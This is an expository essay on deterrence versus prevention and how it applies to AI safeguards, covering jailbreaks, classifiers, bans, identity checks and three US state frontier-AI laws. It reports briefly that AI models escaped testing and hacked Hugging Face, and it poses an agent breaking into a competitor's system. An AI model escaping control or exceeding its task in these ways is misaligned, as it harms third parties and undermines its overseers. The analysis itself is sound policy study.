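# AI risk controls that rely on deterrence, and actors who cannot be deterred

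## How deterrence differs from prevention

Deterrence discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. A preventive control stops the act or makes it harder, whether or not anyone would be punished for it. Governments and companies use both to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. A law that fines developers for breaking a safety rule relies on deterrence, while a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon is preventive and works on everyone who sends one. The distinction is much older than AI, and most of the theory and evidence on when threats work comes from the economics of law and criminology.

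Legal economist Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) illustrates the difference between deterrence and prevention with a reservoir that people might pollute. The authorities can fine the polluters they catch or put up a fence. The fine influences only people who think they are reasonably likely to be caught and who mind the consequences, while the fence keeps people out regardless of how much they have to lose.

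### When the law steps in

Shavell classifies legal methods by when they take effect. Prevention is intervention before the act, as when officials fence a reservoir, refuse a nuclear plant permission to operate or take a gun from someone about to fire it. Act-based sanctions punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when an inspector fines a hotel for having no sprinklers although it has never had a fire. Harm-based sanctions apply only after harm has occurred, as when an injured person sues for damages under accident law. Both kinds of sanction change behaviour only in so far as people expect them.

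The distinction between prevention and deterrence does not match the ordinary use of the word "regulation", because many safety rules are threats even though they apply before anyone is hurt. Requiring a restaurant to pass an inspection before it may open is prevention. If the restaurant may open but risks a penalty for lacking exit signs, it faces an act-based sanction, and an owner who does not mind the penalty will open without the signs. Whether a measure counts as prevention also depends on which act is considered. Shavell observes that people often do things in series, such as brandishing a gun before shooting it. An arrest for brandishing comes after that act but prevents a shooting.

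Shavell argues that the choice between punishing harm, punishing risky acts and preventing those acts depends largely on how effective sanctions would be, which in turn depends on how likely the state is to impose them and how large it can make them. If polluters are hard to catch, or a firm has too few assets for any fine to deter it, physical prevention, such as a fence, may be best. The case for intervening earlier grows as sanctions become less effective. A penalty for the risky act may still deter where a penalty for the harm does not, because it need only match the act's expected harm, which is smaller than the harm if it occurs. If that penalty also fails, prevention is the remaining option.

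Cost can favor either prevention or deterrence. A fence is cheaper than a ring of guards, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive, so traffic law relies on penalties. The state also has a reason to wait for harm when it doesn't know which acts are dangerous, because the harm is evidence of which ones were. In practice the methods overlap. Fire codes require sprinklers, which an inspector can check, and liability for fires gives owners a reason to remove hazards that inspectors won't see, such as oily rags in a closet. Shavell calls much of this application to existing law "frankly conjectural", and the scheme is more useful for identifying the relevant considerations than for weighing them.

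### The arithmetic of a threat

Explaining when a sanction is effective requires some account of the person who faces it. Economists mostly take theirs from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an article first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits.

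Let Y be what the person gets from the offence, in money or otherwise, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the function that converts income into utility. The expected utility of offending is then

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, to whom a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as losing $100 for certain, this reduces to Y − pf, where pf is the expected sanction. If the alternative to offending is worth nothing, the person offends when Y is larger than pf and refrains when it is smaller.

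Suppose an act does harm h to other people, and the state wants it to happen only when the actor's gain exceeds that harm. The actor compares the gain with the expected fine, pf, where p is the probability of being fined and f is the fine. The two comparisons match when pf = h, so the state can set the fine at f = h/p. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, credit the essence of this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789.

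Suppose a workshop can dump a barrel of solvent in a river, doing $1,000 of damage, and inspectors catch one dumper in ten. A fine of $1,000 is then an expected sanction of only $100, and any workshop that saves more than that by dumping will dump. A fine of $10,000 raises the expected sanction to $1,000, which matches the damage. If inspectors catch only one dumper in a hundred, the fine has to be $100,000, which many workshops could not pay.

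The probability of punishment is often low. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, a January 2026 policy brief from Arnold Ventures, reports that American police clear (solve, usually by an arrest) 59% of homicides on average and often less than 15% of property crimes. At 15%, the rule would set the fine at nearly seven times the harm. Even that would be too low, because some cleared cases never end in a conviction.

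Becker concluded from the model that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can save money without losing deterrence by raising the fine as far as possible and cutting detection to match. Catching people costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to doubt this conclusion. People who dislike risk suffer from living under a small chance of ruin, and that suffering is a real harm. If every offence carries the maximum penalty, the law also stops deterring offenders from going on to a worse one. A kidnapper, for example, would face no extra punishment for killing the victim.

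Court errors also weaken deterrence, because a threat depends on the difference between the penalties the guilty and the innocent can expect. If courts wrongly acquit a fraction a of guilty defendants and wrongly convict a fraction c of innocent ones, and the innocent come to court as often as the guilty, the effective sanction falls from pf to (1 − a − c)pf. With a at 20% and c at 10%, the $1,000 threat to the workshop falls to $700. An owner who would save $800 by dumping would refrain if courts made no errors, but dumps when they make errors at these rates.

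### Certainty against severity

Doubling the chance of punishment deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling its size. Human offenders do not seem to respond equally to the two. Judges had long held that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and Becker showed that, if this is true, his model implies that offenders on balance like risk.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, found that changes in police presence consistently deter crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from NIJ, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, summarized another of Nagin's 2013 reviews as saying that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The economists Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, similarly found considerable evidence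 that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity.

A later chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, narrows the claim. The probability of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts, and the judge imposes a penalty. Nearly all the evidence concerns the probability of being caught. A law that makes prison mandatory for everyone convicted raises only the probability of a penalty after conviction, and the research does not show that it deters anyone.

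The studies Nagin trusts most on severity have mixed results. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, where penalties rise sharply at eighteen, offending did not measurably fall at that birthday. Californians with two serious convictions, for whom a third could mean 25 years or more in prison, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, though the cost of the sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, however, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a strong incentive to pay. Nagin interprets these results to mean that severity has steeply diminishing returns. Some unpleasant consequence is necessary, but its first days produce most of the deterrent effect.

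The best measurement of how the certainty of being caught affects crime comes from Denmark. In 2005 Denmark widened the rules for its police DNA database, and within months the share of people charged with a crime whose profile was added rose from 4% to almost 40%. Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, compared people charged just before the change with people charged just after, and found that registration cut reoffending in the first year by 42%. A database also exposes crimes that would otherwise have gone unsolved, so to isolate deterrence they looked separately at charges that police filed too soon after the offence for a laboratory match to have played any part. They estimate that a 1% rise in the probability of detection lowers crime by 2.7%, a large response, although they found no significant effect among older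 offenders.

Newer work on severity qualifies earlier findings without overturning them. In July 2022 the Australian state of Queensland raised all its speeding fines, and for drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit it also raised the penalty points from one to three. Drivers who accumulate twelve points within three years can lose their licence. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, found that reoffending in that band fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%, with no comparable fall where only the fine went up. The fine in that band also rose unusually steeply, from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, so the points may not explain the whole drop. But drivers 31 to 40 km/h over the limit faced an even larger increase in dollars and did not respond in the same way. It seems the kind of penalty can matter more than the amount. Cameras often could not show who was driving,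 and the extra points also led more owners in the 11–12 km/h band to name somebody else as the driver.

Researchers have not settled why certainty matters so much. Becker attributes it to a taste for risk. Nagin points instead to the informal consequences of an arrest, such as family censure and lost standing, which follow whatever the court later decides. His account better explains the narrower finding that being caught matters more than the stages that come after. Mears and Stafford, in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), object that most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact. The objection has some merit, because in Becker's own formula punishment deters no one if either its probability or its severity is zero.

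### Neighbouring effects

In criminology, general deterrence is the effect of a threat on everyone who might offend. It requires people to know about the threat, and fewer do than legislators may suppose. A year after the Queensland reform, two thirds of surveyed drivers could not identify the new lowest speeding bracket. Specific deterrence is the effect of punishment on the person punished. Nagin and colleagues concluded that, compared with penalties outside prison, incarceration leaves later offending unchanged or slightly increases it.

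Prison also prevents crime through incapacitation, which removes a person's ability to act. A prisoner cannot burgle houses, even if they don't fear the sentence. Closing a fraudster's bank account is a milder form of incapacitation. Shavell therefore groups imprisonment for this purpose with fences, as a measure that operates before the act. Like punishment, incapacitation works only if someone first identifies the right person. Imprisonment also prevents less crime as prisoners age, since people released at 40 or over have a rearrest rate for violent crime 56% lower than those released at 24 or under.

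Police patrols are harder to classify as deterrence or prevention. Nagin distinguishes officers who catch offenders after a crime from officers who act as "sentinels", whose presence keeps the crime from happening, and thinks that most of the deterrence from policing comes from the sentinels. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply and fraud rose much less, as one would expect if visible officers had been holding robbery down. *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin 2015) models the effect of police presence as a change in the supply of attractive opportunities for crime, each with its own risk of arrest. This is still deterrence, because the robber stays away for fear of arrest. The officer becomes a preventive control when someone does not care about arrest and has to be held back by force.

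Writers on military strategy use the term "deterrence by denial" for discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A high fence does this when would-be polluters see it and stay away. In Becker's terms, the fence lowers their expected gain, Y, and leaves the expected sanction, pf, unchanged. Deterrence by denial is therefore prevention, because it works without anyone fearing a penalty and also stops those who come anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for an arrangement in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. This is deterrence in a different sense, borrowed from nuclear strategy, and it concerns rival governments rather than people and firms subject to a law.

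## Which AI safeguards depend on punishing someone

The name of an AI safeguard, or the law that requires it, often does not make clear whether the safeguard relies on deterrence. The test in most cases is whether the safeguard would still stop the act, or at least make it harder, if everyone knew that nobody would ever punish them. A filter passes this test because it would still block requests, whereas a criminal penalty would no longer deter anyone.

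A safeguard may depend on punishment to prevent one act but not another. When a social network removes a fake video of a politician, it stops the video from reaching an audience there but does nothing to stop people from making such videos. Whether punishment is needed also depends on the person. Many people would follow a rule without any threat, because they agree with it or have no wish to do harm, and they find the rule useful as information. The test of whether a safeguard depends on punishment therefore concerns people who would do the forbidden thing if nothing stopped them.

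| Safeguard | Kind | Whose act | Would it still stop the act without punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Penalty after harm | User or firm | No |
| Criminal law | Penalty, usually after harm | User or firm | No |
| Usage policies | Penalty for an act | User | No |
| Fines for breaking safety rules | Penalty for an act | Firm | No |
| Logs and identity records | Makes punishment possible | User | No |
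| Watermarks and provenance data | Makes punishment possible | User | No |
| Refusal training | Stops the act | User | Yes, unless the user finds a way round it |
| Input and output classifiers | Stops the act | User | Yes, unless the user finds a way round them |
| Staged or restricted access | Stops the act | Anyone without approval | Yes |
| Withholding model weights | Stops the act | Anyone who would strip out the safeguards | Yes, until the weights leak |
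| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Stops the act | Buyer | Yes, at suppliers that screen |
| Removing harmful content, repairing software flaws | Limits harm afterwards | User | No, but it reduces the harm anyway |
| Account bans | Mixed | User | For as long as it takes to get another account |
| Identity checks | Mixed | User | Only where the check turns people away |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the safeguard works on people who fear nothing. It may still be weak.

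### Threats and the records behind them

Damages and criminal penalties clearly rely on deterrence. Damages also compensate the victim, even when the threat of paying them has changed nobody's behaviour. Criminal law punishes attempts, so it can apply before anyone is hurt, but only after someone has made an attempt.

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. The policy itself doesn't stop anyone from typing a forbidden request, but the company can close the account of someone who does. That threat is the main reason for a user who disagrees with the policy to follow it. The company usually builds its filters from the same list, so they may also block a forbidden use.

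Logs of what users asked and records of who they are depend on punishment, even though they look like technical controls. They raise the probability of a penalty without changing its size. Suppose a fraudster risks a $10,000 fine and has a 1% chance of being traced. The expected sanction is $100. If the AI company keeps logs and the chance rises to 50%, the expected sanction becomes $5,000. Without a fine, the expected sanction is zero with or without logs, so keeping them does not deter the fraud.

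Watermarks and provenance data work the same way. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model puts into the text, images or sound it produces. Provenance data is a record, attached to a file, of how someone made it and with what tool. Both can show that a picture came from a particular company's model. They do not usually name the person who asked for it, so an investigator also needs the company's logs. Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can often remove the provenance data by taking a screenshot.

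These records can also support preventive controls that work even if nobody is punished. A social network can automatically refuse images that carry a watermark, and an AI company can search its logs for harmful requests that its filters missed and then correct the filters.

### Barriers and how well they hold

The two most common barriers are refusal training and classifiers. In refusal training, developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that check the user's input, the main model's output or both, and block whatever they identify as harmful. Developers often use the two together, so that if the model fails to refuse a harmful request, a classifier can still block the request or the answer.

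Users can get past both with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request, for example as fiction or in code. By the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested, although the best protected took its experts hours rather than minutes. Protection that strong stops casual users and many persistent ones, but not a skilled team with enough time.

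Persistence matters because a user loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Suppose one harmful request in ten gets past the refusal training and one in twenty gets past the classifier. If the two fail independently, one in 200 gets past both, though they probably don't, since a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. Even at one in 200, a user who tries 200 different wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 2.5%, provided that the user can't open another account. A classifier is therefore much more effective when something limits the number of attempts.

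Under staged access, a company gives a new model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to people it has approved, and widens the group as it learns more. This keeps out everyone else, including people who don't fear penalties. But limiting who can use a model doesn't protect against what the model does before release. Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

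Most of these barriers depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that users of such a model can more easily remove its safeguards, restore abilities that the developer took out or add new dangerous ones. The developer also can't undo the release if serious harm follows. A user who runs the model on their own computer has no reason to install the classifier. Withholding the weights avoids this, but only until someone steals them or another developer publishes an equally capable model.

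DNA order screening applies at a later step, when someone who has used AI to design a pathogen tries to obtain the physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse to fill any that match. This can stop the person whichever model they used, including an open-weight one, unless they find a supplier that does not screen or can make the DNA themselves.

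### Account bans and identity checks

An account ban is hard to classify because its effect depends on how easily the user can replace the account. A business that has built its product on an AI company's model may lose more from a ban than from a large fine, so it has a strong reason to obey the usage policy. The threat is much weaker for someone who can open another free account in a few minutes with a second email address.

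A ban keeps users out until they open a new account, even if they don't fear losing the old one. The difficulty of opening a new account determines how long the ban keeps them out. It also limits the penalty, because nobody loses more from a ban than what it takes to replace what they lost. A company can therefore make its bans stronger in both respects by requiring a payment card or verified phone number from new customers. If it requires nothing, its bans neither deter nor delay the people most likely to receive them.

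Identity checks also do two jobs. They turn away people who are, say, too young or have no approved reason to use a dangerous tool, and they give the company a name that it can later pass to the police. Only the first job works without the threat of punishment. If a company accepts every valid passport and stores the details, it turns nobody away but makes punishment more likely. A company could instead confirm that a customer works at a licensed biology laboratory and then delete the record, which would keep everyone else out without helping prosecutors. Real checks usually do both jobs. A later section covers how well they identify people.

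### One control, several parties

A classifier easily passes the test for users, but the company that runs it can switch it off. Running a classifier costs money, and one that blocks harmless requests annoys paying customers. Some companies would run one anyway, without any legal threat, because they worry about the harm or about their reputation. Others might do so only because they fear a fine or a lawsuit, in which case the safeguard depends on deterrence.

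The table's "yes" for classifiers is therefore true only of users. A control has to be sorted separately for each party whose conduct it depends on. Prevention aimed at the user can fail because the company was not deterred. If the expected sanction is too small to make the company run a classifier, nothing blocks the user, however good the classifier would have been.

Almost every AI safeguard raises the question of whether blocking one party depends on threatening to punish another. The question does not arise in Shavell's scheme of fences and fines, where one party decides whether to commit one act. Anderljung and Hazell cite American export controls on computing hardware bound for China. Under these controls, Chinese buyers cannot get the chips because American sellers face a penalty for shipping them. A DNA supplier may screen orders out of conviction or because the law would penalize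 it for not doing so.

This arrangement has an obvious attraction for governments. An AI company has an address, revenue and a reputation, and is usually easier to threaten than an anonymous user. The state can use deterrence on the party that responds to it, and so put a barrier in front of a party that doesn't. (Whether the law should also make providers pay for what their users do is a further question.)

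It is uncertain how many companies need the threat of punishment to comply. In *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, but adds that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Even without the law, developers would therefore do some of what it now requires, but probably not all.

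### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that backs the largest AI developers' safeguards with the threat of punishment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

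All three laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger.

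| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Statement the developer must file in order to operate | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
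| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Penalty for not filing the statement | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the texts better, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's definitions almost word for word.

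Nearly everything in these laws is an act-based sanction on a firm. None of the three requires a developer to use refusal training, classifiers or staged access. The developer chooses its own safeguards, describes them in its framework and risks a fine if it departs from what it wrote. The safeguards are barriers to users, but the developer's obligation to maintain them is enforced by the threat of a fine. One weakness is that a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The laws partly counter this by requiring it to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework.

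The filing rules in New York and Illinois rely on deterrence, although they look more like prevention. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. This resembles a licence, but the statement mostly gives names, addresses, owners and contacts. The specific penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is 0.07% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A developer willing to pay could keep operating, like the restaurant owner in Shavell's example who has no exit signs.

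The Illinois audits help make punishment possible. Each year, an auditor with no financial stake in the company must check whether the company has followed its framework, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers or violations. Incident reports help make punishment possible too, but they have another use, because an authority that hears of an imminent danger within 24 hours may be able to limit the harm.

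Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but under all three laws only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. Unless another law supplies a penalty, smaller developers' compliance depends on their goodwill.

The fines are small relative to large developers' income. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois is 0.6%. At revenue of $10 billion, the figures are 0.01% and 0.03%. Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher maximums. A California Legislature analysis lists a cut in SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports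 that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

Another way to judge these amounts is by the rule that the expected fine should match the expected harm. Suppose a developer skips a safeguard in its framework, which adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so the maximum first fine is just large enough if the state is certain to impose it. If the state would discover and punish only one such lapse in ten, the fine is large enough only for lapses that add at most a one in 10,000 chance of that disaster. The penalties a developer faces are somewhat larger, since one release could involve several violations and the laws leave other liability in place. Customers might also leave a company that a court had found in breach of its own safety rules.

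Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so the likelihood of a fine depends on one official in each state. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September a group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Later that month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but stopped short of announcing a lawsuit (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

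The Hugging Face hack exposed a different gap, because SB 53 did not cover it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the legislature's analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, Constantin reported.

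There is a reasonable case for starting with modest penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the expertise, and gives the state means to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws. This fits Shavell's case for waiting when the state does not know which acts are dangerous. A published risk assessment can also inform lawmakers even if the fine behind it deters nobody. But these are stronger reasons for collecting information than for relying on the fines to prevent a catastrophe.

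A federal law could add a form of prevention. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), US senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care can be enforced only after someone breaches it, whereas the government could block a model before its release. But an order to keep a model off the market still relies on the company's fear of what will happen if it disobeys, unless officials can cut off its computers or its customers.

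### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell instead sort safeguards by when they take effect, along a "misuse chain" with three stages. Capability interventions apply while a malicious person is trying to get the means to do harm, and include blocking sexual images in an image generator, keeping weights private and restricting access to chips. Harm mitigation applies once someone has misused the capability, as when a social network identifies a pornographic deepfake and blocks people from sharing it. Harm response comes last, and includes revoking access, punishing the offender and compensating the victim.

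The stages roughly match the sorting in the table. Most capability interventions stop the act without any threat, and legal punishment is a harm response. The two schemes differ on measures that serve more than one purpose. Anderljung and Hazell place loss of access alongside criminal punishment in the last stage, harm response, where its purpose is to deter or to remedy the harm. But they also count it as a capability intervention when a developer monitors for users who keep producing inappropriate content and adjusts their access. The same ban can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether it is seen as a consequence of the last offence or an obstacle to the next. Identity checks by cloud computing providers count as capability interventions in their scheme, although a check that only records names does not stop anyone who is indifferent to punishment.

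The chain is more useful for comparing side effects. Anderljung and Hazell argue that earlier interventions tend to be less targeted, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. For example, a language model barred from producing any text about violence can't help a novelist write a fight scene, but prosecuting people who make threats doesn't affect the novelist. They therefore recommend mitigation and response where these are enough. They think capability interventions are most justified when the possible harm is especially large, when the other stages work poorly on their own, or when a developer can restrict access without much effect on legitimate users.

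How well the other stages work depends partly on the offender, which the chain leaves out. The threat of prosecution does not deter a person who expects never to face a court, but a social network can still take down that person's deepfake. For some harms, then, the failure of deterrence is a reason to improve mitigation before restricting what everyone can do with a model. This argument fails when the first use is a disaster, as it could be with a biological weapon, because mitigation may then come too late to reduce the harm much.

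## What makes an actor impossible to deter

Expecting never to face a court is only one of several reasons why a threat can fail to deter someone, and each calls for a different remedy. For a threat to change what someone does, that person must:

1. know the rule
2. expect investigators to identify them
3. be within reach of a court
4. have something to lose
5. weigh that loss when acting
6. gain less from the act than the expected sanction.

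Most of these conditions correspond to a term in Becker's formula. The chance of identification and the chance that a court can reach the person together make up p, the probability of punishment. The punishment, f, cannot exceed what the person has to lose, and Y is what they gain. The person makes Becker's comparison only if they know the rule and weigh the loss.

Suppose the fine for some misuse of AI is $1 million. A user with $20,000 in savings thinks there is a 10% chance that investigators will identify them, and a 50% chance that a court could then make them pay. A court cannot collect more than the user has, so the expected sanction is 0.1 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $1,000. Raising the fine to $10 million would not change the expected sanction, but keeping logs that raise the chance of identification to 20% would double it to $2,000.

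| Condition | Who is likely to fail it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | New users, people who mistake what they are doing | Publicity, warnings on screen |
| Expects identification | Anonymous users | Logs and identity checks, or barriers that work on everyone |
| Is within reach of a court | Foreign users, attackers who expect to die | Blocking access, stopping the act in advance |
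| Has something to lose | Firms that cannot pay, AI agents | Insurance or approval before operating, a threat to the agent's principal |
| Weighs the loss when acting | Young children, people in psychosis, perhaps AI agents | Barriers and supervision |
| Gains less than the expected sanction | Committed ideologues, firms chasing a very large profit | A larger or likelier penalty, or barriers if none is large enough |

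A remedy aimed at the wrong condition achieves little. Better logs may reveal who a fraudster is, but the fraudster is no more likely to be punished if they live in a country that never extradites its citizens. An on-screen warning won't deter a firm that already knows the rule but has no money to pay a penalty.

### Bentham, Hart and wasted punishment

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives an early list of six cases in which punishment must fail. In the first, the law did not exist when the person acted, and in the second, nobody had announced it. The third covers people whom the threat cannot influence because of "extreme infancy", insanity or intoxication. In the fourth, people do not realise that they are doing the forbidden thing, as when someone causes harm by accident. In the fifth, a person expects something worse than the penalty if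 they refrain, such as violence from someone else. In the sixth, a physical force moves the person's body against their will.

Bentham regarded all punishment as an evil in itself, justified only if it prevents some greater harm. Punishing someone whom the threat of punishment could not have influenced adds their suffering to the harm already done and prevents nothing. On this view, the law excuses small children and the insane because punishing them would serve no purpose.

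In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a gap in Bentham's argument. He accepted that it is useless to threaten a person who cannot respond, but denied that punishing that person must also be useless, because the punishment might still affect others. Some people commit crimes in the hope of passing themselves off as insane or mistaken if they are caught, and a law that accepted no excuses might deter them. Bentham's argument does not address this general deterrence, which depends on what everyone else expects.

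Another legal scholar, Glanville Williams, had defended Bentham's position. If scientific tests can separate the mentally ill from everyone else, then ordinary criminals cannot claim the exemption, and the threat of punishment is as strong for them as ever. Hart replied that people often plead such excuses without real basis, and sometimes succeed, because it is hard to disprove a claim about someone's state of mind. An exemption therefore weakens the law more when it is easier to fake.

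Hart thought the law should recognise excuses such as insanity even if doing so makes its threats less effective, because excuses protect the individual against the claims of society. They let people predict when they will be punished and avoid it by their own choices. If the law also punished accidents, someone could go to jail for a collision in the street.

A 14-year-old might use an AI tool to imitate a teacher's voice and phone in a hoax bomb threat. Bentham's exemption for extreme infancy hardly fits, since most 14-year-olds understand that they can get into trouble. They may give distant penalties less weight than adults do, but that is a difference of degree (the evidence on adolescents comes later). Williams's defence works well for adults, because a 30-year-old cannot pass for fourteen in court, but it fails for other 14-year-olds, some of whom would think twice if they had seen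 a classmate punished. Hart's objection therefore has some force here. So does his concern for fairness, because a young person who can only partly control an impulse has less of a chance than an adult to avoid punishment. That supports milder penalties for teenagers and putting some of the burden of prevention on the tool, since a voice generator that refuses to copy a stranger's voice works equally well against impulsive and calculating teenagers.

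Suppose an AI agent, told to increase a shop's sales, breaks into a competitor's computer system. If no threat affects what the agent does, Bentham's argument applies and punishing it is a waste. (A later section covers experiments on whether threats affect AI agents.) Punishing one agent could deter others only if information about the punishment reached them, through their training or instructions, and changed their behaviour. Deleting the agent might deter its owner, but only by imposing a loss on the owner, which a fine would do more directly.

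Hart's point about false excuses matters more for AI agents than for children. If the law treated an agent's conduct as nobody's fault, a person who wanted to break into a competitor's system could have an agent do it and then claim that the software had misunderstood its instructions. That claim would be very hard to disprove. The futility of punishing agents is therefore no reason to excuse their principals. Hart's case for excuses, however, rests on respect for beings that choose and can be wronged. If an agent has no interests of its own, punishing it would be pointless but not unfair. Shutting it down would still be useful as incapacitation.

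### Undeterrable or under-deterred

An actor is undeterrable if no feasible threat of punishment would change its conduct. Many people and firms that ignore the law are only under-deterred, meaning that present threats are too weak to change their conduct but stronger or more certain ones would.

A fraudster has $100,000 and expects to make $50,000 from a scam. If the chance of punishment is 1%, a fine of the full $100,000 is an expected sanction of only $1,000. The fraudster couldn't pay a larger fine, and so seems impossible to deter. But if better records raised the chance of punishment to 60%, the expected sanction could reach $60,000, and the same fraudster, if indifferent to risk, would give up the scam.

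In practice, an actor is impossible to deter when repairing the missing condition for deterrence is impossible or not worth the effort. A government can publicise an obscure rule, and an AI company can keep better logs. Bringing a foreign user within reach of a court is harder because it requires another government's cooperation, and some of these users work for that government. Fines do little to deter actors with little money. The threat of prison can still deter a poor person, but not a company. The hardest to deter are people who do not weigh consequences and people who want the result more than they fear any penalty a court could impose.

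The word "feasible" in the definition excludes threats that might work but that a decent legal system would not make. A government could perhaps deter some attackers by threatening their children, but carrying out the threat would punish people who had done nothing. Hart's argument for protecting individuals from society's claims applies most strongly to such people.

Neither label means that someone is dangerous. Most small children and most people with psychosis never do anything that would call for a threat, and most other people would obey the law without one. Hart observed that for these law-abiding people, sanctions are mainly an assurance that the minority who would otherwise break the rules will have to follow them too. The people who matter for policy are the much smaller group who want to do serious harm and whom threats do not restrain.

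A government that mistakes under-deterred firms for undeterrable ones may restrict a whole industry when a larger fine would have been enough. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep lengthening prison sentences for attackers who never expect to serve them.

### Deterring terrorists

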